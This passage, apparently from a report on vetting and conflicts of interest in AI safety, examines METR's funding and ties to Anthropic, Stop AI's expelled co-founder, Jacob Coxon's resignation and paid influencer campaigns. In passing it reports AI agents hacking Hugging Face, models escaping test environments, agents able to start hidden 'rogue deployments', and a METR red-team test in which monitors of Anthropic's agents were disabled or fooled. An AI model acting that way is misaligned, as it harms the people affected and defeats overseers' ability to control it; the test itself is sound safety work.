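The same month, Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, with the stated goal of automating all work. Some of Epoch's supporters were furious because they had paid for research to help the world prepare for AI, and three of the researchers were now trying to speed AI up. One critic on the EA Forum called the move a "massive burning of the commons", because people would share information less freely with forecasters who might use it to start a company. Barnett replied that faster progress would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today.

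Forum users then argued about whether Epoch should have hired differently. An organisation that employs only people who expect AI to arrive soon and be dangerous will probably produce forecasts that match their views, but hiring people with a wider range of opinions means sometimes employing someone who later does something the organisation's donors hate. One commenter suggested hiring people with varied beliefs who agree on conduct, such as not using privileged information to found a rival project. Another doubted that anyone could enforce this. California, where many of these people work, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop someone from joining or founding a competitor.

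The founding of Mechanize by former Epoch staff is weak evidence against Epoch's earlier research. One of the founders thought human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away, so he had hardly been exaggerating the pace of progress to attract investors. The departures do show a limit of vetting. Epoch could have asked candidates about shares or past employers, but they could not have declared an interest in a company that did not yet exist.

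### Anthropic's proposal and the campaign against METR

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, "such as METR", the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea.

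The criticism began within days. On September 14, Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. The New York Post followed with an article, which the conservative site Twitchy promoted on September 16 under the headline *NYPost Looks Into Anthropic CEO's Woke Handpicked AI Watchdog Group* (Brett T., 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) appeared a day later. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likened AI evaluators to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation, a field it accuses of censorship.

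Not all the critics were conservatives or opponents of regulation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and argues that embedded evaluators are a poor substitute for government oversight. It is the most careful of the attacks, and it praises METR's candour.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that campaigns for stricter scrutiny of AI companies, argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the criticism. He conceded that well-funded groups were also trying to warn the public about AI and deserved scepticism too. He may be right about who is promoting the criticism, but it could still be true even if their motives are bad.

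When the charges were made, some White House officials and AI executives already saw the existing evaluators as too close to the leading companies, according to the Axios report *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026).

### Barnes's political views

The Foundation for Freedom Online described Barnes as having "advocated for fringe ideological positions like open borders". Even if that is a fair account of her views, they have no obvious bearing on METR's findings, which concern such things as how long a task an AI agent can complete and whether it can evade a monitoring system.

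Evaluators need officials to act on their warnings, and a Republican official who thinks Barnes is a political opponent may discount METR's. METR cannot do much about this without policing its staff's opinions, which would shrink an already small pool of candidates. It could, however, add political views to the nine grounds on which it promises not to discriminate against job applicants. This modest step would let METR show that it judges people on their work.

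METR's reply, as Curi reported it, addressed money and one investigator's family tie but not Barnes's politics. That omission was probably wise, because publicly defending her views on borders would have kept the story in the news for another week, and nobody had explained how those views could have changed a result.

### Effective altruism and a shared outlook

METR's connections to effective altruism are easier to document and more relevant. It grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded. Its donors include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both came out of the movement. Several METR staff used to work at Open Philanthropy.

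METR says openly that it thinks humanity could lose control of AI systems broadly more capable than people, and that the world needs early warnings. This belief is a legitimate reason to look for signs of that risk, but it could also lead METR to read an unclear result as alarming.

METR's published findings don't consistently lean towards alarm. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, a result that sceptics of AI quoted for months. Its first report on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside companies reached mixed conclusions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises for donors. Agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden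 a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

An organisation trying only to frighten people would have left out the second half. This does not prove that METR is unbiased, since a shared outlook can shape which risks it studies. Its reports cover job losses and surveillance less than trade unionists or civil liberties lawyers would, for instance. METR's findings are best treated as evidence about loss of control, and a company it finds safe in that respect may not be safe in others.

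### Tracing the money

Bass claimed that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". He noted that Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures. By Bass's figures, the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He said that Good Ventures funds most of the organisations around METR, and that METR therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic.

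The claim runs together several different kinds of tie.

| Alleged tie | Evidence | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies | No direct payment |
| Anthropic gives METR free use of its models | METR discloses this | Help in kind |
| Coefficient Giving funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million | Gyges reports the grant but cannot prove that anyone meant the money for METR | Indirect dependence |
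| Investors in Anthropic support METR's other donors | METR names the donors, and some of the investments are public | Indirect dependence |
| METR and Coefficient employ people from the same circles | Staff biographies | Shared outlook |

It is wrong to describe METR as being on Anthropic's payroll, because a company does not pay for a shareholder's grant and cannot stop it. The description better fits Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic also chose to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced it is paying Accenture, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

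Free model usage is closer to payment. Gyges points out that Anthropic's main product is tokens, the units of text in which companies sell access to their models, and estimates that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR needs some of them to test models, but it also uses them for general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR could fix this by accepting free tokens only for assessments and buying the rest.

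METR could probably survive the loss of any one funder, though it would hurt. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The $10 million from RAND equals about a seventh of that, though it may not be included in the total. METR names more than a dozen other sources, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street.

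The critics missed some indirect ties. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt took part. METR receives grants from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn. The investors' holdings may have changed since 2021. Still, METR's supporters include more Anthropic investors than a reader would guess from its promise to take no money from AI companies.

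If Bass's figure is right, a report that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would cost Good Ventures about $77 million on paper, more than METR's six months of commitments. A donor in that position has a motive to prefer gentle reports. But for the motive to affect a finding, the donor would have to care more about the shares than about the risk, let METR know it, and have enough influence for METR to give in. Nobody has produced evidence of any of these steps. The shares also belong to a foundation, so a fall in their price would reduce Moskovitz's giving, not his personal spending.

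Bass's theory also predicts opposite errors. He argues that METR must protect Anthropic's share price, and that it profits from public fear of AI. The first motive would make its reports on Anthropic too mild, and the second too alarming. Because the theory can explain either result, it is hard to test against METR's record.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's objection to the RAND connection was instead that RAND gets more than half of its money from the US government. It sees METR as a potential arm of the state, while Gyges complains that METR has none of a state regulator's powers. METR has some government income, including a small contract to advise the European AI Office, but this gives it no reason to favour Anthropic.

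METR's rule on donations is stricter than some of its peers'. It refuses gifts made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, whereas Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees. But METR's wording covers only employees, and a former Anthropic employee with a large shareholding has much the same financial interest as a current one. METR could address most of this problem by publishing, next to each assessment, which of its large donors are known to hold shares in the company.

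### Former colleagues, friends and a spouse

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that AI companies were on track to impose unprecedented risk on society and that competition pushed all of them to neglect safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face.

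Critics read his move as further proof that METR and Anthropic are one network. The move could bias him for or against Anthropic, because he may feel loyal to his old team, whose fears he describes with sympathy, or he may want to justify having left. He did not say in his essay whether he still owned Anthropic shares. Owning them would be a more serious conflict of interest than either feeling. Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, so he would have to sell any shares he has before assessing Anthropic.

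METR's staff list also includes Josh Engels, who previously worked at Google DeepMind. Barnes has ties to Anthropic's rivals too. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress, and at OpenAI she checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release. If past employment determined loyalty, METR's staff would be loyal to several competing companies.

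Friendships between METR's staff and AI company employees may matter more. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, under which an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have to step aside, and the same would apply to the managers who control the auditor's career. Gyges thinks METR would have to recuse itself from Anthropic altogether by that standard.

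The comparison with financial auditors is useful but has limits. Auditors can follow strict conflict-of-interest rules because there are hundreds of thousands of them, and a firm with a conflict can hand the client to another. If METR applied the same rules today, it might have nobody left who could do the work. It could instead apply them only to the people who lead a report or approve its wording, and let colleagues with closer ties give technical advice.

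The most specific charge concerned the Hugging Face attack, which METR investigated for OpenAI. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. METR's spokesperson told Curi that he joined only after the investigation had finished. The dates are consistent with this, since METR published its findings on August 26 and Axios reported his appointment on September 9. But organisations seldom fill a board seat in two weeks, so the important date is when the couple first knew the appointment was likely. METR could have settled the matter by giving that date. The investigator now has an obvious reason to stay out of METR's work on OpenAI.

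METR summarises its conflict policy as a commitment to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Disclosure is a real protection, and it is how critics learned about the shared office. It works less well for friendships than for money, because a reader who learns that an investigator has friends at Anthropic still can't tell whether those friendships led the investigator to soften a sentence.

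A better guide to METR's independence is what it has published about the companies it is said to be afraid of offending. In March 2026 one of its researchers reported on three weeks spent inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. Acting in place of a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, so current models would find this very hard to do. The criticism was specific and unflattering, but Anthropic had agreed to the test. Publishing findings that a company did not invite will be a harder test of METR's independence.

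### What Anthropic can remove

On October 15, Anthropic gave METR the access it had promised. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require METR to remove some sensitive information.

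On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR says at the start that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

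The position had been much better six months earlier, when METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from a few marked exceptions, none of the four companies it covered had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The two reports addressed different questions, and the speed of a company's research is closer to a trade secret than the behaviour of its agents is. Still, the trend counts against the hope that deeper access would let the public see more.

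METR handled the redactions well. It had negotiated the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended on hidden material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic's caution is also understandable, because attackers could steal confidential material from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for some public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

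Even so, the redactions make METR's personal and financial ties more important, because readers who can't see the evidence can't check METR's reasoning for themselves. Experts could interpret that evidence in more than one way, so these readers are relying on the judgement of a few people at METR. Anthropic could reduce that reliance by showing the same material to a second evaluator and letting both publish whether they agree.

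METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors went far beyond that. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people, few of whom work on evaluations, could keep track of a company with thousands of employees. These are strong objections to calling METR a regulator, but much weaker objections to its reports, which can be accurate even if METR cannot enforce anything.

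### Whether anyone else could do the work

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do. Much of this is true. An evaluator needs to know how these systems behave during training to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities or a company's tests are flawed, and few people have seen that without working at an AI company.

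The alternatives proposed in September also had problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models, but the reviewers would then be the developers' rivals instead of their friends. A former Trump adviser nominated the programmer John Carmack. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI for clients, but its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said many existing evaluations look only at performance and miss problems such as how often a model writes insecure software.

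The argument from scarce skills is weaker for some parts of the job. An accountant can trace donations, a statistician can check whether a sample is large enough, and an experienced investigator can notice that a witness has avoided a question, all without having worked at Anthropic. METR's hiring shows that people can learn the specialist parts. It has recruited researchers from PhD programmes, and a member of its staff once said that only two or three employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. Another participant in that discussion disagreed, and recognised about half the names from years around the field. Both could be right, since people can spend a long time in a community without holding such a job.

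The scarcity of qualified evaluators also explains why METR has conflicts of interest, but it doesn't make them harmless. If only 50 people can do a piece of work and all of them have friends at the company, the public may have to accept an evaluator with friends there, but it doesn't have to accept the one with the closest friends or let that person write the conclusion alone.

Using evaluators with different conflicts of interest would help more than searching for one with none. Anthropic pays Accenture, so Accenture has a commercial reason to please it, but its consultants are less likely to share an office or a worldview with Anthropic's researchers. METR takes no fee but has social ties to those researchers. If both evaluators saw the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, a critic would need a separate explanation for why each was wrong.

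## Public communicators: Stop AI's co-founder and Jacob Coxon

Unlike METR's employees, the people the public takes to speak for AI safety are not chosen by any organisation. These public communicators include protest leaders, authors, video makers and employees who resign in public. Outsiders judge the field partly by them, whether or not any organisation has employed or vetted them. Sam Kirchner became one by co-founding a small protest group, Stop AI, which warned police in November 2025 that he might be dangerous. Jacob Coxon became one overnight when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and critics soon asked who was behind him.

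### Stop AI's break with Sam Kirchner

Kirchner co-founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024. He and other early members had met on the chat server of PauseAI, a much larger group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI, and they thought its methods were too polite. Stop AI preferred sit-ins, blockades and getting arrested. Police arrested Kirchner in February 2025 for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office.

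He often publicly committed to non-violence, and his friends believed him. They also found him hot-headed and dogmatic. He expected AI to wipe out humanity soon and often talked about the possibility that it would kill his sister.

In late October 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message. Hall and another organiser, Wynd Kaufmyn, later described what followed.

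| November 2025 | Events, mostly as Hall and Kaufmyn describe them |
|---|---|
| Sunday 16 | Kirchner argues with other members over the wording for a demonstration and walks out. That evening he demands access to the group's money, and punches Hall several times in the head when Hall refuses |
| Monday 17 | Kirchner apologises, but tells Hall that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members call the police, and nothing comes of it |
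| Later that week | Kirchner misses a court hearing. Members find his flat unlocked and empty, call the police again and warn AI companies |
| Friday 21 | Kirchner posts before dawn that he has left Stop AI. OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices |
| Saturday 22 | Stop AI names Kirchner on X |

Hall is the alleged victim. Kaufmyn did not see the punches, but she went to hospital with him, and he showed a reporter his discharge form. The reporter could not reach Kirchner for comment. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

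OpenAI told its staff that an activist had expressed interest in physically harming them and might have tried to acquire weapons. A senior member of its security team added that there was no sign of an active threat, according to a Wired report quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Stop AI was more cautious, writing only that Hall had feared Kirchner "might procure a weapon", in a statement quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*. It also called Kirchner "one of our members", an odd description of a co-founder.

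Stop AI handled the emergency well on the whole. Its members warned the companies even though doing so was bound to produce headlines linking the group to a threat of violence. That fits Coombs's advice to protect the people at risk before the organisation's reputation. The group could have warned the companies sooner, since Kirchner had allegedly hit a colleague and renounced non-violence days before he disappeared. But the police had known since Monday, and until Kirchner disappeared the group thought it could manage the problem privately.

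An ordinary financial control also helped. Although Kirchner had co-founded the group, he could not access the money without someone else's agreement.

### How protest groups enforce non-violence

A protest group that wants mass support can hardly interview every supporter and check their references, and it would have trouble knowing what to look for. Kirchner's friends noticed his intensity, and one talked to him about toning it down, but fear and intensity are common among people who think AI may soon kill everyone, and nearly all of them are harmless. An adviser to Stop AI had seen friction within the group but nothing that suggested an assault, and afterwards felt responsible for missing the danger.

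The groups therefore depend on conduct rules and a willingness to expel people. PauseAI counts property damage as violence and forbids volunteers to do anything illegal or disruptive, such as trespassing, barricading gates or chaining themselves to doors. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, says its protesters stand in one place and perhaps speak a message, without stopping anyone from going to work. After Kirchner disappeared, PauseAI disavowed him.

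Under PauseAI's rules, an organiser can spot a breach early, because someone who climbs a fence has broken them long before hurting anybody. Stop AI expects some of its members to break the law, so its leaders can learn little from an arrest about whether a person is becoming dangerous. But PauseAI's caution means giving up civil disobedience, which has a long and often honourable history. People who find its protests futile may also leave for a group with looser rules, as Stop AI's founders did.

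Techdirt blames the wider movement, arguing that "doomer" rhetoric helped to radicalise Kirchner and that abstract fears about technology can turn into threats against the people who build it. His fears do seem to have driven him, and Hall wanted less frightening messages. But the same warnings have reached millions of people who have threatened nobody. The case is a poor reason for campaigners to hide a danger they believe is real, though they can reasonably conclude that they should explain what lawful action frightened listeners can take.

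After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, journalists questioned both groups. Stop AI posted that it had removed Kirchner and another co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025. It said it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its current leaders were committed to non-violence. Fortune reported that Reichstadter had gone to jail in early December for allegedly breaching a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

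The word "always" invited an argument about the assault on Hall. Stop AI could have answered better by saying that it had expelled a founder within days and called the police itself. Even that would not have ended the association, because reporters still use both men's names to explain what Stop AI is.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In seven posts on X he wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither company was "acting responsibly". He accused them of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself.

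*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by September 13, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read it. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* described a freakout on Capitol Hill and said the researcher had gone from obscurity to national prominence literally overnight.

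His message was not new. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable resignations or joint statements over safety at the leading companies since 2023, including July's open letter from more than 1,100 employees. Joe Benton made similar complaints when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, and few people outside the field noticed.

Coxon's former colleagues gave him unusual support. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for public relations staff, describes these endorsements as a bigger communications problem for Anthropic than the resignation.

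Organisations outside the company also supported him. The consumer group Public Citizen issued a statement in response to his warning, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* made him the lead story of an issue a week after he resigned. Neither organisation had hired him, but their support made him look more like a representative of the field.

### Whether Coxon was sincere

The best evidence for Coxon's sincerity is that he gave up his Anthropic shares. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of them vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That answers the common suspicion that AI companies' staff exaggerate the technology's dangers to make it sound powerful and valuable.

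Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked towards human-level AI for decades and rejects most of the movement's fears, looked into Coxon's past in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He reported that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. Coxon also received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that tracks nonprofit funding. Goertzel admits that he could not check the figure in public records.

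If these details are right, Coxon was probably worried about AI before he worked on it. This undermines the popular story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and was horrified. But it also makes him more likely to be sincere, since he would have held the same belief for years and then made sacrifices to act on it. Goertzel himself thinks the fear "seems heartfelt".

A long-held belief creates a different problem, because someone who joins a company already expecting catastrophe may interpret everything there as confirmation. Readers could have allowed for that if Coxon had mentioned his background in his first interviews. It would also have been fair to ask why someone with these fears had spent three years making models more capable.

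### Whether anyone helped him

Goertzel's larger charge is that Coxon's resignation was part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". He points out that 80,000 Hours, the career advice organisation, has for years encouraged people to join AI companies and change them from within. He also notes that Coxon told TIME he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts warning about advanced AI.

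These facts fit Coxon acting alone as well as they fit a coordinated campaign. Thousands of people have read 80,000 Hours' advice, and a worried researcher who leaves a company may naturally want to warn the public. A scholarship paid four years earlier does not show that the donor directed anything. Goertzel has good evidence that Coxon belonged to a movement, but much less evidence that the movement planned his resignation.

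Goertzel's theory is also hard to reconcile with the other accusations made that week. Kevin Bass had just argued that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares gave the organisations around METR a reason to protect the company. Goertzel blamed much the same network, and also noted Moskovitz's early investment, for an attack that embarrassed Anthropic. People in the same movement can disagree, but if they did here, that is a reason to doubt that one set of donors was directing both sides.

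On September 24, the technology news outlet Pirate Wires made a more specific allegation. In *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), unnamed sources said that DEY., a PR firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, timed to overlap with Coxon's announcement. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of frontier AI.

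The claim about Coxon's interviews is plausible, because someone new to the media who suddenly gets hundreds of requests needs help sorting them. DEY. offering that help after the thread spread would be unremarkable. The claim about Soares matters more, since it would mean that the firm knew about the resignation beforehand, but it depends on one anonymous source. Soares co-wrote a bestselling 2025 book about the danger of AI and gives many interviews, so an overlap could be a coincidence. DEY.'s dated booking emails would settle the question.

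Coxon had prepared to some extent. ContentGrip reports that his thread appeared alongside a Wall Street Journal exclusive, so he or someone acting for him must have spoken to the newspaper first. Many people who resign over a principle do this without professional help.

Even a well-planned launch would not explain the size of the response. A journalist argued in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, that no artificial campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a much better image. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks Coxon happened to reach a public that was ready to be alarmed. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face over the summer, and AI had produced startling results in mathematics. PBS also connected the resignation to the summer's announcements that models had escaped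 their test environments.

Lambert's explanation of the thread's reach is the most convincing, particularly because earlier resignations with similar messages spread much less. But it does not explain who arranged the interviews. Although a publicist cannot make a post spread that far, one can do a lot to turn a viral post into weeks of television appearances.

### Whether he disclosed the help

According to Pirate Wires, Coxon had insisted that he was not working with any third-party organisation. If DEY. was already booking his interviews by then, he misled people. If the firm began later, the denial may have been true at the time but needed correcting afterwards. He might also have understood "working with" to mean taking instructions or money, so his answer could have been honest but unhelpful. Pirate Wires did not give the date of the denial, and its summary of the story included no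 reply from Coxon, DEY. or MIRI.

The important missing fact is who paid the firm that helped Coxon. If it worked for free or Coxon paid it himself, its involvement would reveal little about whose message he was delivering. If another AI safety organisation paid, viewers had a reason to know, just as they would want to know if OpenAI were paying the publicist of a researcher who called AI safe.

This has little bearing on whether Coxon was right about Anthropic. Hubinger and Amodei knew far more about the company than any publicist, and both largely agreed with him in public. But a communicator who asks people to trust a warning they cannot check needs a reputation for candour, as Epoch AI learned over its contract with OpenAI. Coxon could have avoided most of the argument by saying in his first interview who was helping him and who was paying for it.

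### Paid attacks and invented voices

Opponents of AI regulation have also run hidden campaigns. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote largely pro-industry articles. Some attacked "AI doomers", and others accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Only three of the articles took a cautious view of AI.

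The reporter, Philip Dowdell, followed the links in the influencers' posts. Many passed through a tracking address that he connected to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and other actions. He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most posts showed no sign of sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future. Other campaigns had links to a group connected with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Urban Legend declined to comment.

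The tracking links are strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence of which clients paid for each one. They show that somebody was paying to spread attacks on people with views like Coxon's, but they don't show that anyone paid for a particular attack on Coxon. Goertzel, for example, signed his essay and explained how he came to write it. Model Republic has an interest in the dispute because the Midas Project, which runs it, campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies.

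The site has reported similar patterns before. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* described more than a dozen conservative accounts that attacked the same AI bill within 27 hours. They used almost identical arguments, and two made the same typing error.

Some X accounts that appear to support AI safety may be fake. According to Obsolete, Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". If the connection is right, an industry-funded group was helping to create the kind of extremist that its allies blame on the safety movement. PauseAI and Stop AI cannot remove such an account the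 way they can expel a member.

Reporters can be fake too. In April 2026 "Michael Chen", supposedly of The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the email came from a generic address and contained loaded questions and the title of a supposedly unwritten article. Calvin passed it to Johnston, who concluded that AI had probably written both the email and most of the site. The same site had condemned PauseAI after the attack on Altman's home, as PauseAI complained in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

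PauseAI relayed Model Republic's suspicion that OpenAI was behind the site. OpenAI says it has given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or Build American AI. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had used an AI news platform without its knowledge, and that it had dismissed the vendor.

### What organisations do about spokespeople

Organisations have the most control over the people they employ to speak. MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research. One of its recruits, who had taught high school English for 19 years, admits in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* to still struggling to find a voice after six months in the job, whereas Coxon had about a day to find one.

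Media training usually involves practice interviews with hostile questions and feedback on the answers. For AI safety, it should at least cover who is paying for the speaker's work and what the speaker would say to a listener frightened enough to consider violence, since both subjects caught people out in these cases. Calvin's experience suggests it should also cover how to check that a reporter is real before answering.

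Many organisations also require approval for public statements, which makes sense for claims about the organisation's own conduct, legal disputes or unpublished findings. Effective Ventures extended the requirement to everything its staff said about FTX, and lost trust as a result. If Anthropic had stopped Hubinger from replying to Coxon, it might have drawn less attention that week, but the public would not have seen the most informative endorsement of Coxon's warning. An organisation that exists to warn people about danger should let staff disagree with it in public, and ask only that they get the facts right and protect confidential information.

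Staff who speak publicly often say that their views are their own, which works reasonably well for junior employees but badly for leaders. OpenAI says that its president, Greg Brockman, supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for the company. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, replied that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because the company's executives fund it. The head of a safety organisation who backed a protest group in a personal capacity would face the same problem.

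Paid promotion is harder to control because the speaker appears independent. An agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Lorenz received the offer herself and exposed it. US advertising rules generally require people to disclose payment for promoting a product, but they do not clearly cover paid political opinions, so a funder that wants disclosure should require it in the contract.

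AI safety funders also pay video creators. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, has a Digital Media Accelerator for people who make online content about AI. Before funding a creator, an organisation can watch a good sample of their old videos, check whether they disclosed past paid work, and ask about other sponsors and anything embarrassing that might surface.

The contract should require the creator to name the funder in every video it pays for, leave the creator free to criticise the funder, and allow the funder to stop paying if the creator threatens or encourages violence. A funder that demands approval of each script makes the creator its spokesperson, and will find it much harder to dissociate itself from a video that goes wrong.

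## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

About three weeks after Jacob Coxon chose to leave Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety or for working closely with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it also lost trust over the contracts it gave to departing staff.

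### The dismissals and contracts of 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the previous November.

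*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, retells Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was only a redacted safety document that he had sent to outside researchers, and he thinks an earlier memo did him more harm. He says he sent the board that memo, about protecting OpenAI's secrets from Chinese espionage, after a major security incident. HR then gave him an official warning for it and called his worry racist and unconstructive, according to Aschenbrenner. He also says that before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman.

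He also says OpenAI told him it dismissed him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the memo. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can punish a real breach more harshly when the employee has already annoyed it.

A month later the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which barred them indefinitely from criticising the company. Staff who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

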